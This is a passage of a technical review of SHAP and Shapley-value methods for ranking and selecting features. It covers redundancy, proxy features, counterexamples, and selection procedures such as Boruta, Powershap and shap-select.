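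Many training programs use random subsets of cases or features, so when two features carry the same information, the random seed can determine which one the model relies on. Interventional SHAP values will reflect that choice. Sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP and SAGE add their own randomness. The SAGE program reports confidence intervals for its sampling error, but these do not cover differences between retrained models.

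Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, measured how much selected features vary from sample to sample. They used XGBoost on two synthetic datasets with six known relevant features. The datasets differed in class balance, with either 100 or 200 cases of the rarer class per feature. They selected the top six features in each of 100 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement. On their stability scale, 1 means the same selection every time, and they count scores above 0.75 as excellent.

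| Ranking | Stability, 100 cases per feature | Stability, 200 cases per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| SAGE value | 0.74 | 0.81 |

With 100 cases per feature, both rankings almost never found exactly the right six features. With 200, SAGE usually did, but mean absolute SHAP values rarely did. The mean area under the ROC curve on test data was 1.0 throughout, so an analyst would not have noticed the wrong selections from the model's test performance. Wallsberger and colleagues caution that their results come from a few synthetic datasets.

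### Can Shapley values rank features reliably?

Even a perfectly stable ranking may not identify the best group of features. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, examine this problem for single predictions. They look for a set of features that gives a high expected output when known, while the remaining features give a low one:

$$\max_{S}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big].$$

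This objective is closely related to two common tests of a ranking, which track the model's output while revealing features from the top of the ranking down or from the bottom up.

They prove a limit on every attribution method that is linear in the value function, including the Shapley value. With more than three features, there are pairs of feature sets for which no rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee better than random guessing about which set scores higher. This is because the method compresses $2^N$ coalition values into $N$ numbers. The proof allows any value function, so the problem remains when the value function is based on losses instead of predictions, as in SAGE.

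A second result is that the top $k$ features in a Shapley ranking are the best set of that size for an additive approximation of the value function. The ranking is therefore only as good as that approximation. For example, suppose A, B and C add 3 days to a prediction when all three are known and nothing otherwise, while D always adds 1.2 days. The Shapley values are 1, 1, 1 and 1.2. The top three features are D and any two of the others, which together add 1.2 days, whereas A, B and C add 3. On Li and colleagues' objective, the Shapley choice scores 0.6 and the set A, B and C scores 0.9.

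TreeGrad-Ranker drops linearity and optimises the objective directly. It treats each feature as known with some probability, calculates how the objective changes as each probability changes, and combines these gradients into scores as it improves the probabilities. Li and colleagues report significantly better results than Shapley rankings on both tests. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the method optimises something close to what the tests measure. The scores rank features by how much they raise one prediction, so a feature that strongly lowers the prediction comes last, whereas a ranking by absolute SHAP values would put that feature near the top.

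## Where a SHAP ranking and the best set of features differ

A SHAP ranking scores features one at a time, but a model uses them together, so the highest-scoring features are not always the best set. The ranking can place a redundant feature above a needed one, and a feature that the model uses can score zero on every real case.

### Redundant features can score high

Fryer and colleagues illustrate redundancy with three people sharing a taxi. Players 1 and 2 live on the way to player 3's home, and the fare depends only on the farthest stop. It is 3 to player 1's home, 7 to player 2's and 10 to player 3's. Player 1 adds 3 to the fare if he comes first in the order and nothing otherwise, so his Shapley value is 1. Player 2 adds 7 if he comes first and 4 if only player 1 is ahead of him, which averages to 3 over all orders. Player 3 gets the other 6. If the players were features and the fare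 measured a model's accuracy, player 3 alone would be enough to reach full accuracy, yet players 1 and 2 would get 40% of the credit.

The ranking does at least put player 3 first. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) proves that if one feature makes another redundant, but not the other way round, the first has the larger Shapley value. The proof assumes that the value function rewards accurate probabilities and that a causal graph captures all the independences in the data. In the river example, the level in the town likewise ranks first, followed by the upstream level and then rainfall. In such cases the order is right, but it is hard to know how many features to keep.

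This guarantee does not cover a feature that becomes redundant only when several others are known. In Ma and Tourani's counterexample, the target $Y$ and a proxy $Z$ are each the sum of the same three independent causes plus their own noise. The causes and noise terms are all normal with a variance of 4. Once all three causes are known, $Z$ adds no information about $Y$, so the Markov boundary consists of the three causes. The value of a set of features is the $R^2$ of a linear regression of $Y$ on them.

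| Features in the regression | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| One cause | 0.25 |
| $Z$ | 0.56 |
| Two causes | 0.50 |
| $Z$ and one cause | 0.58 |
| $Z$ and two causes | 0.63 |
| Three causes, with or without $Z$ | 0.75 |

The Shapley value of $Z$ is 0.255, and that of each cause is 0.165. $Z$ scores high because it carries information about all three causes, so it adds a lot when most of them are unknown. An analyst who keeps the top three features gets $Z$ and two causes, with an $R^2$ of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the three causes. Removing the lowest-ranked feature step by step doesn't help, because the first feature removed is a cause. An analyst who stops when $R^2$ drops keeps all four features, including the redundant $Z$.

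A redundant feature can have a larger Shapley value than all the features in the Markov boundary combined. In Ma and Tourani's second example, two yes-or-no features, A and B, determine how likely the target is to be 1, and it is usually 1 when they agree. A third feature, C, has four possible values and influences both A and B. Either A or B alone predicts the target with 52.5% accuracy, C alone with 82%, and A and B together with 90%. C adds no predictive information once A and B are known, but its Shapley value is 0.219, compared with 0.181 for A and B combined.

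How much this matters depends on what the ranking is used for. In a causal graph of the kind Ma and Tourani assume, the Markov boundary consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. A ranking with $Z$ on top would mislead a scientist looking for causes, since $Z$ neither causes the target nor results from it.

Missing the exact Markov boundary may reduce prediction accuracy only slightly. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan (2026) tested six regression methods on 3,450 synthetic tasks with 40 to 1,000 features. Training on the true boundary often improved predictions substantially, especially when there were many features and few of them mattered. Many other sets also gave better predictions than using all the features, but boundaries estimated from data rarely did.

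### Does the model use the redundant feature?

Ma and Tourani's Shapley values describe what a model could learn from each set of features, whereas SHAP values describe a model already trained on all the features, and that model may ignore $Z$.

Fryer and colleagues tested this by training XGBoost on a million cases simulated from the same design. The mean absolute SHAP value was 1.4 for the proxy $Z$ and 1.1 for each cause, so SHAP also ranked $Z$ first. SAGE, which divides the reduction in loss among the features, gave $Z$ a value of 1 and each cause a value of 4.

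A perfectly fitted model would predict the sum of the three causes and ignore $Z$. For that model, the scores depend more on how the method fills in missing features than on whether it divides the loss or the output, as the following calculation shows.

| Measure | Proxy $Z$ | Each cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, perfect model, interventional | 0 | 1.60 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, perfect model, conditional | 1.21 | 1.15 |
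| Mean absolute SHAP value, XGBoost, as reported | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| SAGE value, perfect model, interventional | 0 | 4 |
| SAGE value, perfect model, conditional | 4.08 | 2.64 |
| SAGE value, XGBoost, as reported | 1 | 4 |

Both SHAP and SAGE rank the causes first with the interventional expectation and the proxy first with the conditional one. Fryer and colleagues do not say which version of SHAP they used, but their numbers are close to the conditional ones. They may have used path-dependent Tree SHAP, which is designed to approximate the conditional expectation, whereas the SAGE program uses the interventional one. The experiment therefore probably compared two ways of handling missing features as well as two measures of importance.

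The same explanation fits their simulation of the second example, where the mean absolute SHAP values were 1.43 for C and 0.50 and 0.40 for the other two features. A perfect model would ignore C, so interventional SHAP on the log-odds scale would give C zero and the other two 1.13 each.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* makes this argument in general terms. The best possible predictor does not depend on a feature that is redundant given the others, so any measure that only changes the model's inputs independently will give that feature zero. Conditional SAGE can give such a feature a positive value, as it did in a simulation where two features were correlated at 0.6 and only one affected the target.

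The argument requires real models to behave like the best predictor. The paper tested this on 12 standard types of model and two more complex ones, trained on simulated data with correlations of up to 0.9 between features. Permutation importance was negligible for redundant features in almost every case. In neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, it was sometimes slightly positive when correlations were high, but much lower than for the features that mattered. The XGBoost model above also seems to have used $Z$ a little, since the SAGE value of $Z$ was 1, not 0.

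Near-identical features can get sizeable SHAP scores even when their combined effect is close to zero. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two features had almost the same values and neither was needed, but the fitted linear model included the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. This term is close to zero for every real case. Interventional SHAP, however, scores its two halves separately. If both features have a standard deviation of 1, each gets a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.29. *A Principled Approach* treats this as an error in estimating the model and excludes features that are exact functions of others, but an analyst ranking that model's features would still see two sizeable scores.

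Real datasets also contain near-duplicate features. In *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features*, Lee and Miyamoto (2025) explained a model that predicts the band gap of 270 inorganic compounds, which governs how well a material conducts electricity. One of the model's 18 features measured how much atomic mass varied among a compound's elements, and another did the same for atomic number. Mass and atomic number rise together across the periodic table, so the two features were nearly interchangeable. Lee and Miyamoto warn that strong correlations can lead analysts to overestimate a feature's importance.

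Lee and Miyamoto removed seven strongly correlated features before computing the final ranking. To choose between two correlated features, they didn't use SHAP but retrained the model without each one in turn, and kept the feature whose removal significantly increased the error. If neither removal did, they dropped the feature less correlated with the band gap. A model using the top five of the remaining 11 features had an error of 0.254 electronvolts, compared with 0.247 for the original model.

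Other researchers have tried to make the scores account for redundancy among features. *Markov-Boundary Consistent Feature Attribution* proposes a value function that accounts for causal structure without requiring the user to know it. Zheng and Raskutti modify the Shapley framework to test for redundancy directly.

### Needed features can score low

Fryer and colleagues reverse the problem in their "secret holder" game. Player 1 earns nothing alone but knows a secret that raises any team's payoff to the maximum of 10. Players 2 and 3 each earn 7 alone and only 7 together.

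| Team | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 |
| Player 2, or player 3 | 7 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 7 |
| Players 1 and 2, or players 1 and 3 | 10 |
| All three | 10 |

Player 1 adds nothing if he comes first and 3 otherwise, so his Shapley value is 2. The other two get 4 each. Selecting the two highest-ranked players gives a team worth 7, but pairing player 1 with either of them would give 10. The case where player 1 comes first has a weight of one third and lowers his Shapley value, even though nobody would choose him alone. Players 2 and 3 also both get credit for a contribution that only one of them needs to make.

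The second problem gets worse as the number of duplicates grows. Suppose a hospital records ten almost identical blood markers of inflammation. The model uses their average, and together they shift the predicted stay by a mean of 2 days. Each marker then has a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.2 days. If age scores 0.5 and the analyst drops every feature below 0.25, all ten markers are dropped, although as a group they matter four times as much as age. If the hospital had recorded only one of the markers, it would have scored 2 and been kept.

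Whether this happens with interventional SHAP depends on the model. If a lasso used only one marker, interventional SHAP would give that marker the full 2 days. A random forest tends to spread its splits over all ten, because only a random subset of features is available at each split. Conditional SHAP divides the credit about equally in both cases. Fryer and colleagues point out that the symmetry axiom leads to nearly equal credit for two features with nearly equal roles, even though feature selection should keep only one of them.

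Measuring importance by leaving out one feature at a time would make the problem worse. In a linear model, this measure equals the feature's squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. For ten near-identical markers that part is almost zero, so each marker would score close to zero instead of a tenth of the total. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* replies that a lower score is appropriate if the aim is to measure what a feature contributes that no other feature does.

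*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes spread importance across correlated features and sometimes gave them values of opposite sign. The researchers took the 25 features with the highest SHAP scores and removed the lower-ranked member of each highly correlated pair until 20 were left. They kept all of the top ten because removing any of them often made the model worse.

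This procedure removes duplicates that reach the top 25, but it cannot recover a group whose members all rank lower. To catch such a group, the analyst has to look for correlations before ranking. The analyst can then treat each group as a single feature in the Shapley calculation, so that its members are known or missing together. The ten blood markers would score 2 as a group, and the analyst could then choose one of them.

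### Features the model uses can score zero

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that dropping a feature can be unsafe even when its mean absolute interventional SHAP value is exactly zero. In their counterexample, the values of two features always lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring depends on both features, yet the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. Interventional SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the researchers chose the outputs there so that the first feature's contributions cancel. They found these outputs with linear programming, which works because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs.

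The table illustrates the cancellation with a model's output for nine combinations of two features. Only the four combinations without parentheses occur in real data, and they are equally common.

| | $x_1 = -1$ | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = 1$ | (3) | 0 | (−3) |
| $x_2 = 0$ | −1 | (0) | 1 |
| $x_2 = -1$ | (3) | 0 | (−3) |

In the real case on the right, $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and the output is 1, while the average output is 0. If $x_1$ is revealed first, interventional SHAP fills in $x_2$ from the whole dataset, where it is 0 half of the time and 1 or −1 otherwise. The expected output is then the average of 1 and −3, so it falls from 0 to −1. If $x_2$ is revealed first, the expected output stays at 0, and $x_1$ then raises it to 1. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0. The contributions of $x_1$ cancel in the same way in the real case on the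 left, and in the other two real cases $x_1$ contributes nothing in either order.

All the credit goes to $x_2$, although $x_2$ is 0 in both the case with output 1 and the one with output −1. Without $x_1$, the best available prediction is 0 for every case.

Exact conditional SHAP values cannot fail in this way. They are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in the right-hand case of the grid. More generally, multiplying a feature's conditional SHAP value by the model's output and averaging over the data gives the feature's Shapley share of the output's variance. No marginal contribution to that variance can be negative, so a share of zero means that every contribution is zero, including the one made when the feature is added last. The other features therefore already determine the output for all real cases.

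The ring is a constructed example, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not show that ordinary training produces such exact cancellation. But a developer could produce it deliberately, much as Frye and colleagues trained a model whose interventional SHAP value for sex was zero.

### Shuffling the data first

As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately, then averaging the absolute SHAP values of the shuffled rows. Shuffling keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features, so the average also covers combinations of values that never occur in the original data. In the grid, the shuffled data include the four corners, where the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 2 or −2. Its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as that of $x_2$.

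They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every such combination if and only if the model's output does not depend on the feature at any of them. The real cases are among these combinations, so a feature whose SHAP value is zero at all of them is safe to drop.

A second theorem covers scores that are small but not zero. Suppose the model has $d$ features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$, there is a function $g$ that does not use the feature and satisfies

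$$\mathbb{E}^*\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big] < d^2\epsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over shuffled data.

The proof writes the SHAP value as $Af - Bf$, where $Af$ averages the values of coalitions that contain the feature and $Bf$ averages the values of those that do not. $Bf$ does not depend on the feature, so if the SHAP value is small, $Af$ hardly depends on it either. To get from $Af$ back to $f$, the proof uses the full coalition, whose value is $f$ itself and whose weight in $Af$ is $1/d$. Undoing the average therefore magnifies an error by at most a factor of $d$, and a squared error by at most $d^2$. SHAP values here lie between −1 and 1, so their mean square cannot exceed their mean absolute value, $\epsilon$.

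The bound is weak in practice. For any model with outputs between 0 and 1, a constant prediction of 1/2 has a squared error of at most 0.25, so the theorem is informative only if $d^2\epsilon$ is below 0.25. With 20 features, that requires $\epsilon$ below 0.000625. If the output is a probability, a feature that moves it by an average of just 0.1 percentage points exceeds this limit.

Much of the weakness comes from the last step of the proof. Without that step, the bound is $d^2$ times the mean squared SHAP value. With 20 features, this bound is informative whenever the root mean square SHAP value is below 0.025, a much easier condition to meet. The factor $d^2$ also covers the case where all the features interact at once. If no interaction involves more than $k$ features, $k^2$ can replace $d^2$. For a sum of trees of depth 6, $k$ is at most 6, so the factor is 36 instead of 400.

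Both forms of the bound limit the average error on shuffled data, not on real data. If realistic combinations are only a tiny part of the shuffled ones, the error on real cases could be much larger than this average. A high score after shuffling also doesn't show that a feature is needed. In the earlier model $f = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$, both features would get high scores, although $x_1$ alone is enough to reproduce every real prediction because the two inputs are always equal in real data.

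Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a similar theorem for Kernel SHAP, with the bound $d^2(\epsilon + \eta)$. Here $\epsilon$ is the mean absolute Kernel SHAP value on the shuffled data, and $\eta$ is the gap between sample averages of this kind and the values they approach as the sample grows. The theorem applies directly to Kernel SHAP's output, so it does not require a separate proof that the estimates are close to the true SHAP values. But it gives no formula for $\eta$, so users cannot calculate the bound. The researchers say that better methods exist for eliminating features, and they offer shuffling as a safeguard for people who already use SHAP to do so.

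### What a different value function can fix

Fryer and colleagues stress that some of these failures depend on the value function. The interventional expectation gives no credit to a proxy that a perfect model doesn't use, while the conditional expectation detects the feature that the ring hides. Other failures remain with either expectation.

The secret holder is one of them. Fryer and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases of a similar situation with three independent features,

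$$Y = 2X_2 + 2X_3 + 2.2X_1X_2 + 2.2X_1X_3 + \text{noise}.$$

Because the features are independent, the conditional and interventional expectations are the same. The mean absolute SHAP values were 0.97 for $X_1$, 1.52 for $X_2$ and 1.48 for $X_3$. The SAGE values, in the same order, were 4.6, 5.8 and 5.9. $X_1$ ranks last on both measures, although both of the best pairs contain it.

SAGE fails here because it splits each interaction equally between its two features. The two single-feature terms each have a variance of 4, and the interactions each have a variance of 4.84, so the exact SAGE values are 4.84 for $X_1$ and 6.42 for each of the others. The pair $X_2$ and $X_3$ explains a variance of only 8, because neither interaction helps without $X_1$. The pair $X_1$ and $X_2$ explains 4 + 4.84 = 8.84. An equal split is a reasonable way to assign credit, but someone choosing a pair of features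 needs to know which interactions that pair would preserve.

In this example, the wrong pair explains only about 10% less than the best one. Fryer and colleagues also varied the two coefficients over a grid from −2 to 2, measuring a model's value by its likelihood. The ranking gave the wrong pair only when the interaction coefficient exceeded the single-feature coefficient in absolute value by less than about 0.4. With a much stronger interaction, $X_1$ would rank first, and with a weaker one, $X_2$ and $X_3$ would be the best pair.

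The proxy example shows a limit of every feature ranking, including those based on Shapley values. In the $R^2$ table, the best single feature is $Z$, the best pair is $Z$ and one cause, and the best set of three leaves $Z$ out. No single ranking of the four features can have these sets as its top one, two and three. Whether an analyst should measure $Z$ therefore depends on how many features they can measure.

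Adding features can also make a model worse, for example when there are too few cases to fit them all. A smaller set may then have a higher value than the full one. The efficiency axiom still requires the Shapley values to add up to the value of the full set, so they divide credit for a model that the analyst does not intend to use. Computing them exactly means evaluating every possible set of features, and Fryer and colleagues note that anyone who has done so can pick the best set without computing Shapley values.

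## Procedures that select features with SHAP values

Procedures that select features with SHAP values differ mainly in how they set the cut-off for keeping a feature and how often they retrain the model. Some train only one model before the final one, while the oldest trains thousands.

### Shapley values of accuracy

Cohen, Dror and Ruppin (2005), in *Feature Selection Based on the Shapley Value*, introduced the contribution-selection algorithm twelve years before SHAP. A coalition's value is the accuracy, on validation data, of a classifier trained on those features alone. With no features, the classifier always predicts the most common class. The forward version has four steps:

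1. Draw many short random orders of features, for example 20 features each. Add the features in each order one at a time to those already selected, train a classifier at every step, and record the change in accuracy.
2. Average each feature's changes to estimate its contribution.
3. Select the features with the largest contributions, up to a fixed number per round, if they exceed a threshold.
4. Repeat with the remaining features until no contribution exceeds the threshold.

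The backward version starts with all the features and removes those with the lowest contributions in each round.

Using short orders saves time but relies on the assumption that important interactions involve few features. If each order contains only one feature, the algorithm becomes ordinary forward selection, which can miss interactions. On a dataset of internet advertisements, no feature changed the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on its own, so ordinary forward selection chose no features. With orders of 20 features, the forward algorithm chose 8 of the 1,558 features and reached 95.6% accuracy on test data.

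The algorithm recalculates the contributions in every round because they depend on which features it has already selected. On Arrhythmia, a dataset about irregular heartbeats, selecting one feature considerably raised the contribution of another. Recalculating with 500 orders of 20 features requires training 10,000 classifiers per round, even before cross-validation. Cohen and colleagues therefore used fast classifiers such as naive Bayes and decision trees.

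They compared the algorithm with ordinary forward selection, two filters, random-forest importance and models without selection. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, with the number of features kept in parentheses.

| Dataset (features) | Backward version | Forward version | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters1 (1,579) | 98.6 (51) | 96.5 (10) | 100 (30) |
| Reuters2 (1,587) | 93.2 (109) | 90.1 (14) | 91.4 (5) |
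| Arrhythmia (278) | 84.2 (21) | 74.2 (28) | 80 (40) |
| Internet Ads (1,558) | 96.1 (158) | 95.6 (8) | 95.75 (70) |
| Dexter (20,000) | 93.3 (717) | 92.6 (100) | 94 (230) |
| Arcene (10,000) | 86 (7,200) | 81 (600) | 83 (6,600) |
| I2000 (2,000) | 90.9 (1,100) | 86.3 (500) | 90.9 (1,060) |

The backward version was best or tied for best on five of the seven datasets. Cohen and colleagues explain that when there are few cases, forward selection can pick a feature that helps only by coincidence and then leave out an informative one. But some of the differences are tiny. On I2000, which has only 22 test cases, the difference between 90.9% and 86.3% is one case. On Arcene, the backward version kept most of the features, which would not help someone who wants to measure fewer of them.

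In *Interpretable feature subset selection*, Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020) avoid both the repeated rounds and the user-chosen threshold. They value a set of features by how much it reduces a linear classifier's training error. They keep every feature whose Shapley value exceeds $c/n$, where $c$ is the error with no features and $n$ is the number of features. They report better results than recursive elimination and a standard filter in most cases. However, the Shapley values add up to $c$ minus the error that remains with all features, so the cut-off is never below the average Shapley value. If all features contribute equally and some error remains, the rule keeps none of them.

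### One ranking and a cut-off

The simplest procedure ranks the features of a single model by mean absolute SHAP value and keeps the top $k$ or all those above a threshold. Rules for choosing $k$ or the threshold can look objective but be arbitrary. A rule that keeps every feature above the median retains half of them, even if all but three are noise. Another rule, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in a study of alcohol misuse, keeps features that score at least twice the average. It can never keep more than half of the features, and it keeps none if all are equally important.

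The scores also describe only the first model. If that model does not use one of two equivalent features, the unused feature may score zero even though it could replace the other after retraining. *REFRESH* (2024) therefore groups correlated features before estimating the effect of removing them.

A similar effect can occur in real data. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly removed the feature with the highest SHAP score and retrained the model. In one dataset, the top feature was a rating of general health. Removing it changed the model's accuracy, initially 0.73, by less than 0.01, because other features had a similar association with the outcome.

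### Recursive elimination

Recursive elimination updates the ranking as it removes features:

1. Train a model on the current features, usually with cross-validation.
2. Compute the mean absolute SHAP values and drop the lowest-ranked feature or group of features.
3. Repeat until a minimum number of features remains or a stopping rule applies.

ING Bank's *feature elimination* page documents a program of this kind, ShapRFECV, which can also retune the model's settings in every round. The example in ING Bank's *Automatic Feature selection techniques* starts with 50 features, drops 20% per round until 5 remain, and uses five-fold cross-validation. If the program rounds down the number to drop, it evaluates 13 feature sets and trains 65 models, compared with 230 models if it dropped one feature at a time. The example's code comments point readers to the mean training score to find the best round,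 but the validation score, which the program also reports, is a better guide because training scores tend to favour larger sets.

In other programs, the user sets the final number of features. An example in CatBoost's Python documentation cuts 100 features to 10 in three steps, although 20 of the 100 are informative. According to its *Select features* page, CatBoost also lets the user choose approximate, regular or exact SHAP calculations.

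*TuneAhead* (2026) predicts the results of fine-tuning a model before full training begins. It first screens features by mean absolute SHAP value and by whether each feature pushes predictions in the expected direction. It then drops features one by one and stops when the cross-validated error would rise by more than 0.01, which leaves 24 features. If this rise is measured only from the previous feature set each time, ten drops could raise the error by as much as 0.1.

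Retraining changes the ranking because the new model relies more on the remaining features that carry the same information as those removed. In the earlier example, ten near-identical blood markers each have a score of 0.2 days, and age has a score of 0.5. Suppose the program drops one feature at a time, and each new model spreads the markers' total of 2 days equally over those that remain. Each marker's score rises to 0.4 when five are left and to 0.67 when three are left. Age, still at 0.5, now ranks last, so the program drops it next and keeps three near-identical markers.

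Validation error would reveal this mistake, because it would rise once age was removed. An analyst who fixes the number of features in advance and ignores that error would miss it. Dropping many features at once creates the opposite risk, since the procedure could remove all ten markers before their SHAP scores rise.

### Shadow features

Another way to set a cut-off is to measure how high a useless feature can score. *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) does this with shadow features, which are shuffled copies of the real ones. Shuffling breaks any link with the target, so a shadow feature can score well only by chance. The Boruta algorithm keeps features that repeatedly score higher than the best shadow feature.

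Boruta is designed to find every relevant feature, not the smallest useful set. Kursa and Rudnicki point out that a fall in accuracy after removing a feature shows that it matters, but that a feature can be relevant even if removing it doesn't lower accuracy. They tested Boruta on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features. Five of these carry the signal, 15 are combinations of those five, and the rest are noise. Boruta kept 20 features, the correct number, after 51 random-forest runs that took almost two hours.

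The original Boruta uses permutation importance. Keany's *BorutaShap* (2020) uses SHAP values instead and works with any tree-based model. The following example of one round uses invented numbers, with mean absolute SHAP values as the scores.

| Feature | Score | Score of its shadow | Hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.30 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Blood pressure | 0.42 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Inflammation marker | 0.26 | 0.15 | Yes |
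| Weekday of admission | 0.17 | 0.09 | No |
| Room number | 0.08 | 0.18 | No |

The best shadow feature scores 0.20, so only features above 0.20 get a hit. The weekday scores higher than its own shadow but does not pass this threshold. The program then discards the shadows, creates new ones by shuffling and trains another model.

A decision requires several rounds. The Python package pyBIA contains an adapted version of BorutaShap that tests each feature's hits against a rate of one in two. It multiplies the resulting p-value by the number of features (a Bonferroni correction). If the product is below 0.05, it accepts a feature with many hits and rejects one with few. With five features, pyBIA accepts a feature that has hits in all of the first seven rounds, because $5 \times (1/2)^7 = 0.039$, and rejects one that has seven misses. After 20 rounds, the default limit, a feature needs at least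 16 hits to be accepted. One with 11 hits remains "tentative", and the user can either run more rounds or decide by comparing median scores.

The one-in-two rate makes the test strict. A noise feature should beat all the shadows in only about one round in six when there are five shadows, and in about one round in 101 when there are 100. A feature that beats all 100 in 20% of rounds is performing far better than noise, but the test would eventually reject it. The package arfs lets users replace the highest shadow score with a lower percentile, which keeps more weak features but also more noise features.

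According to the package description of *Boruta-Shap*, the program is faster than the original and selects better subsets, and explaining a representative subsample instead of every case can cut its running time by up to 80%. The description gives no accuracy figures. A user reports in *Feature Selection with BorutaShap* that the program computes SHAP values on the whole dataset even when set to use only test data. pyBIA's code does the same. An overfitted noise feature can then get an inflated score, although overfitting also raises the shadow features' scores.

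### Random features

BorutaShap doubles the number of features in every model. *Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) adds only one random feature. Each run draws new random values for it, trains a model on 80% of the data, and computes mean absolute SHAP values on the other 20%. A feature's p-value is the share of runs in which it scores below the random feature's average. The default threshold is 0.01, so with ten runs a feature must beat that average in every run.

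This p-value is too low, as Verhaeghe and colleagues acknowledge. The correct formula adds one to both the number of failures and the number of runs, so the lowest possible p-value after ten runs is 1/11, or about 0.09. They use the simpler formula because it needs fewer runs, and rely on a power calculation to compensate.

After the first ten runs, Powershap measures the gap between each feature's average score and that of the random feature, in units of their pooled standard deviation. It then calculates how many runs a t-test would need to detect a gap of that size with 99% probability. By a normal approximation, a gap of one standard deviation needs about 22 runs and a gap of two needs about 6. The program continues until it has done enough runs for every feature that currently passes. But more runs do not remove every chance result. The random feature changes each time, while a noise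 feature in the data stays the same, so its accidental correlation with the target can recur in every run.

On simulated data with 5,000 cases, Powershap found all the informative features when there were up to 250 features, 125 of them informative, and it selected few noise features. When 450 of 500 features were informative, it found only about 38% of the informative ones. Rerunning it on the unselected features until it found no more raised this to 73%. The simulations contained no redundant features, because Verhaeghe and colleagues regard such features as informative and do not try to remove them.

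The Powershap paper also compares Powershap with BorutaShap, ordinary forward selection and shapicant, which shuffles the target instead of the features. The table gives the number of features each method kept and the time it took in seconds.

| Dataset (features) | Powershap | BorutaShap | shapicant | Forward selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon (500) | 22 (132 s) | 10 (186 s) | 30 (632 s) | 8 (10,483 s) |
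| Gina priori (784) | 105 (184 s) | 37 (299 s) | 106 (812 s) | 26 (68,845 s) |
| Scene (294) | 36 (115 s) | 14 (220 s) | 56 (749 s) | 15 (12,496 s) |
| CT location (384) | 123 (459 s) | 162 (543 s) | 74 (1,553 s) | 75 (56,879 s) |
| Appliances (30) | 24 (34 s) | 24 (48 s) | 10 (134 s) | 13 (1,913 s) |

Verhaeghe and colleagues report that Powershap's predictive performance was the best or tied for best on all five datasets. They left every method at its default settings, so tuning could change the comparison. On Gina priori, using all 784 features worked as well or better, so the benefit there was a smaller model. A later version, *LLpowershap* (2024), uses SHAP values of the logistic loss, which can identify features that make predictions worse.

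*SHAPoint* (Meirman, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses random features more simply than Powershap. The method builds medical risk scores, which give a patient points for age, blood pressure and so on. It trains one model with one or more random features added, then selects features from the top of the SHAP ranking until it has $k$ of them or reaches a random one. Because it does this only once, luck matters more than in Powershap. A noise feature has about an even chance of ranking above a single random feature, and about one chance in eleven of ranking above all of them if there are ten.

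On data from 70,000 patients, SHAPoint chose systolic blood pressure, age and cholesterol from 11 features. A score using these three predicted cardiovascular disease with an area under the ROC curve of 0.784, compared with 0.799 for the full XGBoost model. With five features, SHAPoint's score beat that of a rival method, FasterRisk, on this dataset (0.792 against 0.778) but did worse on breast-cancer data (0.984 against 0.992). Meirman and colleagues compared complete risk scores, which also depend on how each method assigns points, so these results are only indirect evidence about feature selection.

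### Regressing the target on SHAP values

A feature can beat random noise in a SHAP ranking and still make predictions worse, because SHAP values do not use the target. Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues (2024), in *shap-select*, bring the target back in with a regression:

1. Train one model on the training data.
2. Compute its SHAP values on validation data.
3. Regress the validation targets on those SHAP values, using logistic regression for classification.
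4. Drop the feature with the lowest t-value (its coefficient divided by the standard error), and refit the regression on the rest. Repeat until no features are left.
5. Keep the features with positive coefficients that are significant at the 5% level.

If the model were perfect, every coefficient would be 1, because the SHAP values would add up to the target. A coefficient near zero means the feature's contributions do not bring predictions closer to the truth, and a negative one means they move predictions away from it. For the earlier model $f = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where the truth is $2x_1$, the coefficients would be close to 1 and 0. If $x_2$ had a true effect of −0.1, its coefficient would be about −0.2. For a linear model, the procedure amounts to an ordinary significance test of each feature on the validation data, except that it also rejects features whose effect in that data has the opposite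 sign from their effect in the model.

Step 4 handles duplicate features. Two identical useful features can both appear insignificant because the regression cannot separate their effects, but once one is removed, the other becomes significant. A tiny lasso penalty also helps separate them. The procedure cannot select a feature that the original model did not use, because its SHAP values are all zero. For targets with several classes, the program corrects the p-values for the number of classes but not for the number of features. With 100 noise features, a few would probably appear significant by chance.

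Kraev and colleagues tested the method on one dataset of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained XGBoost on the features each method selected. The F1 score combines the share of fraudulent transactions the model detects with the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent.

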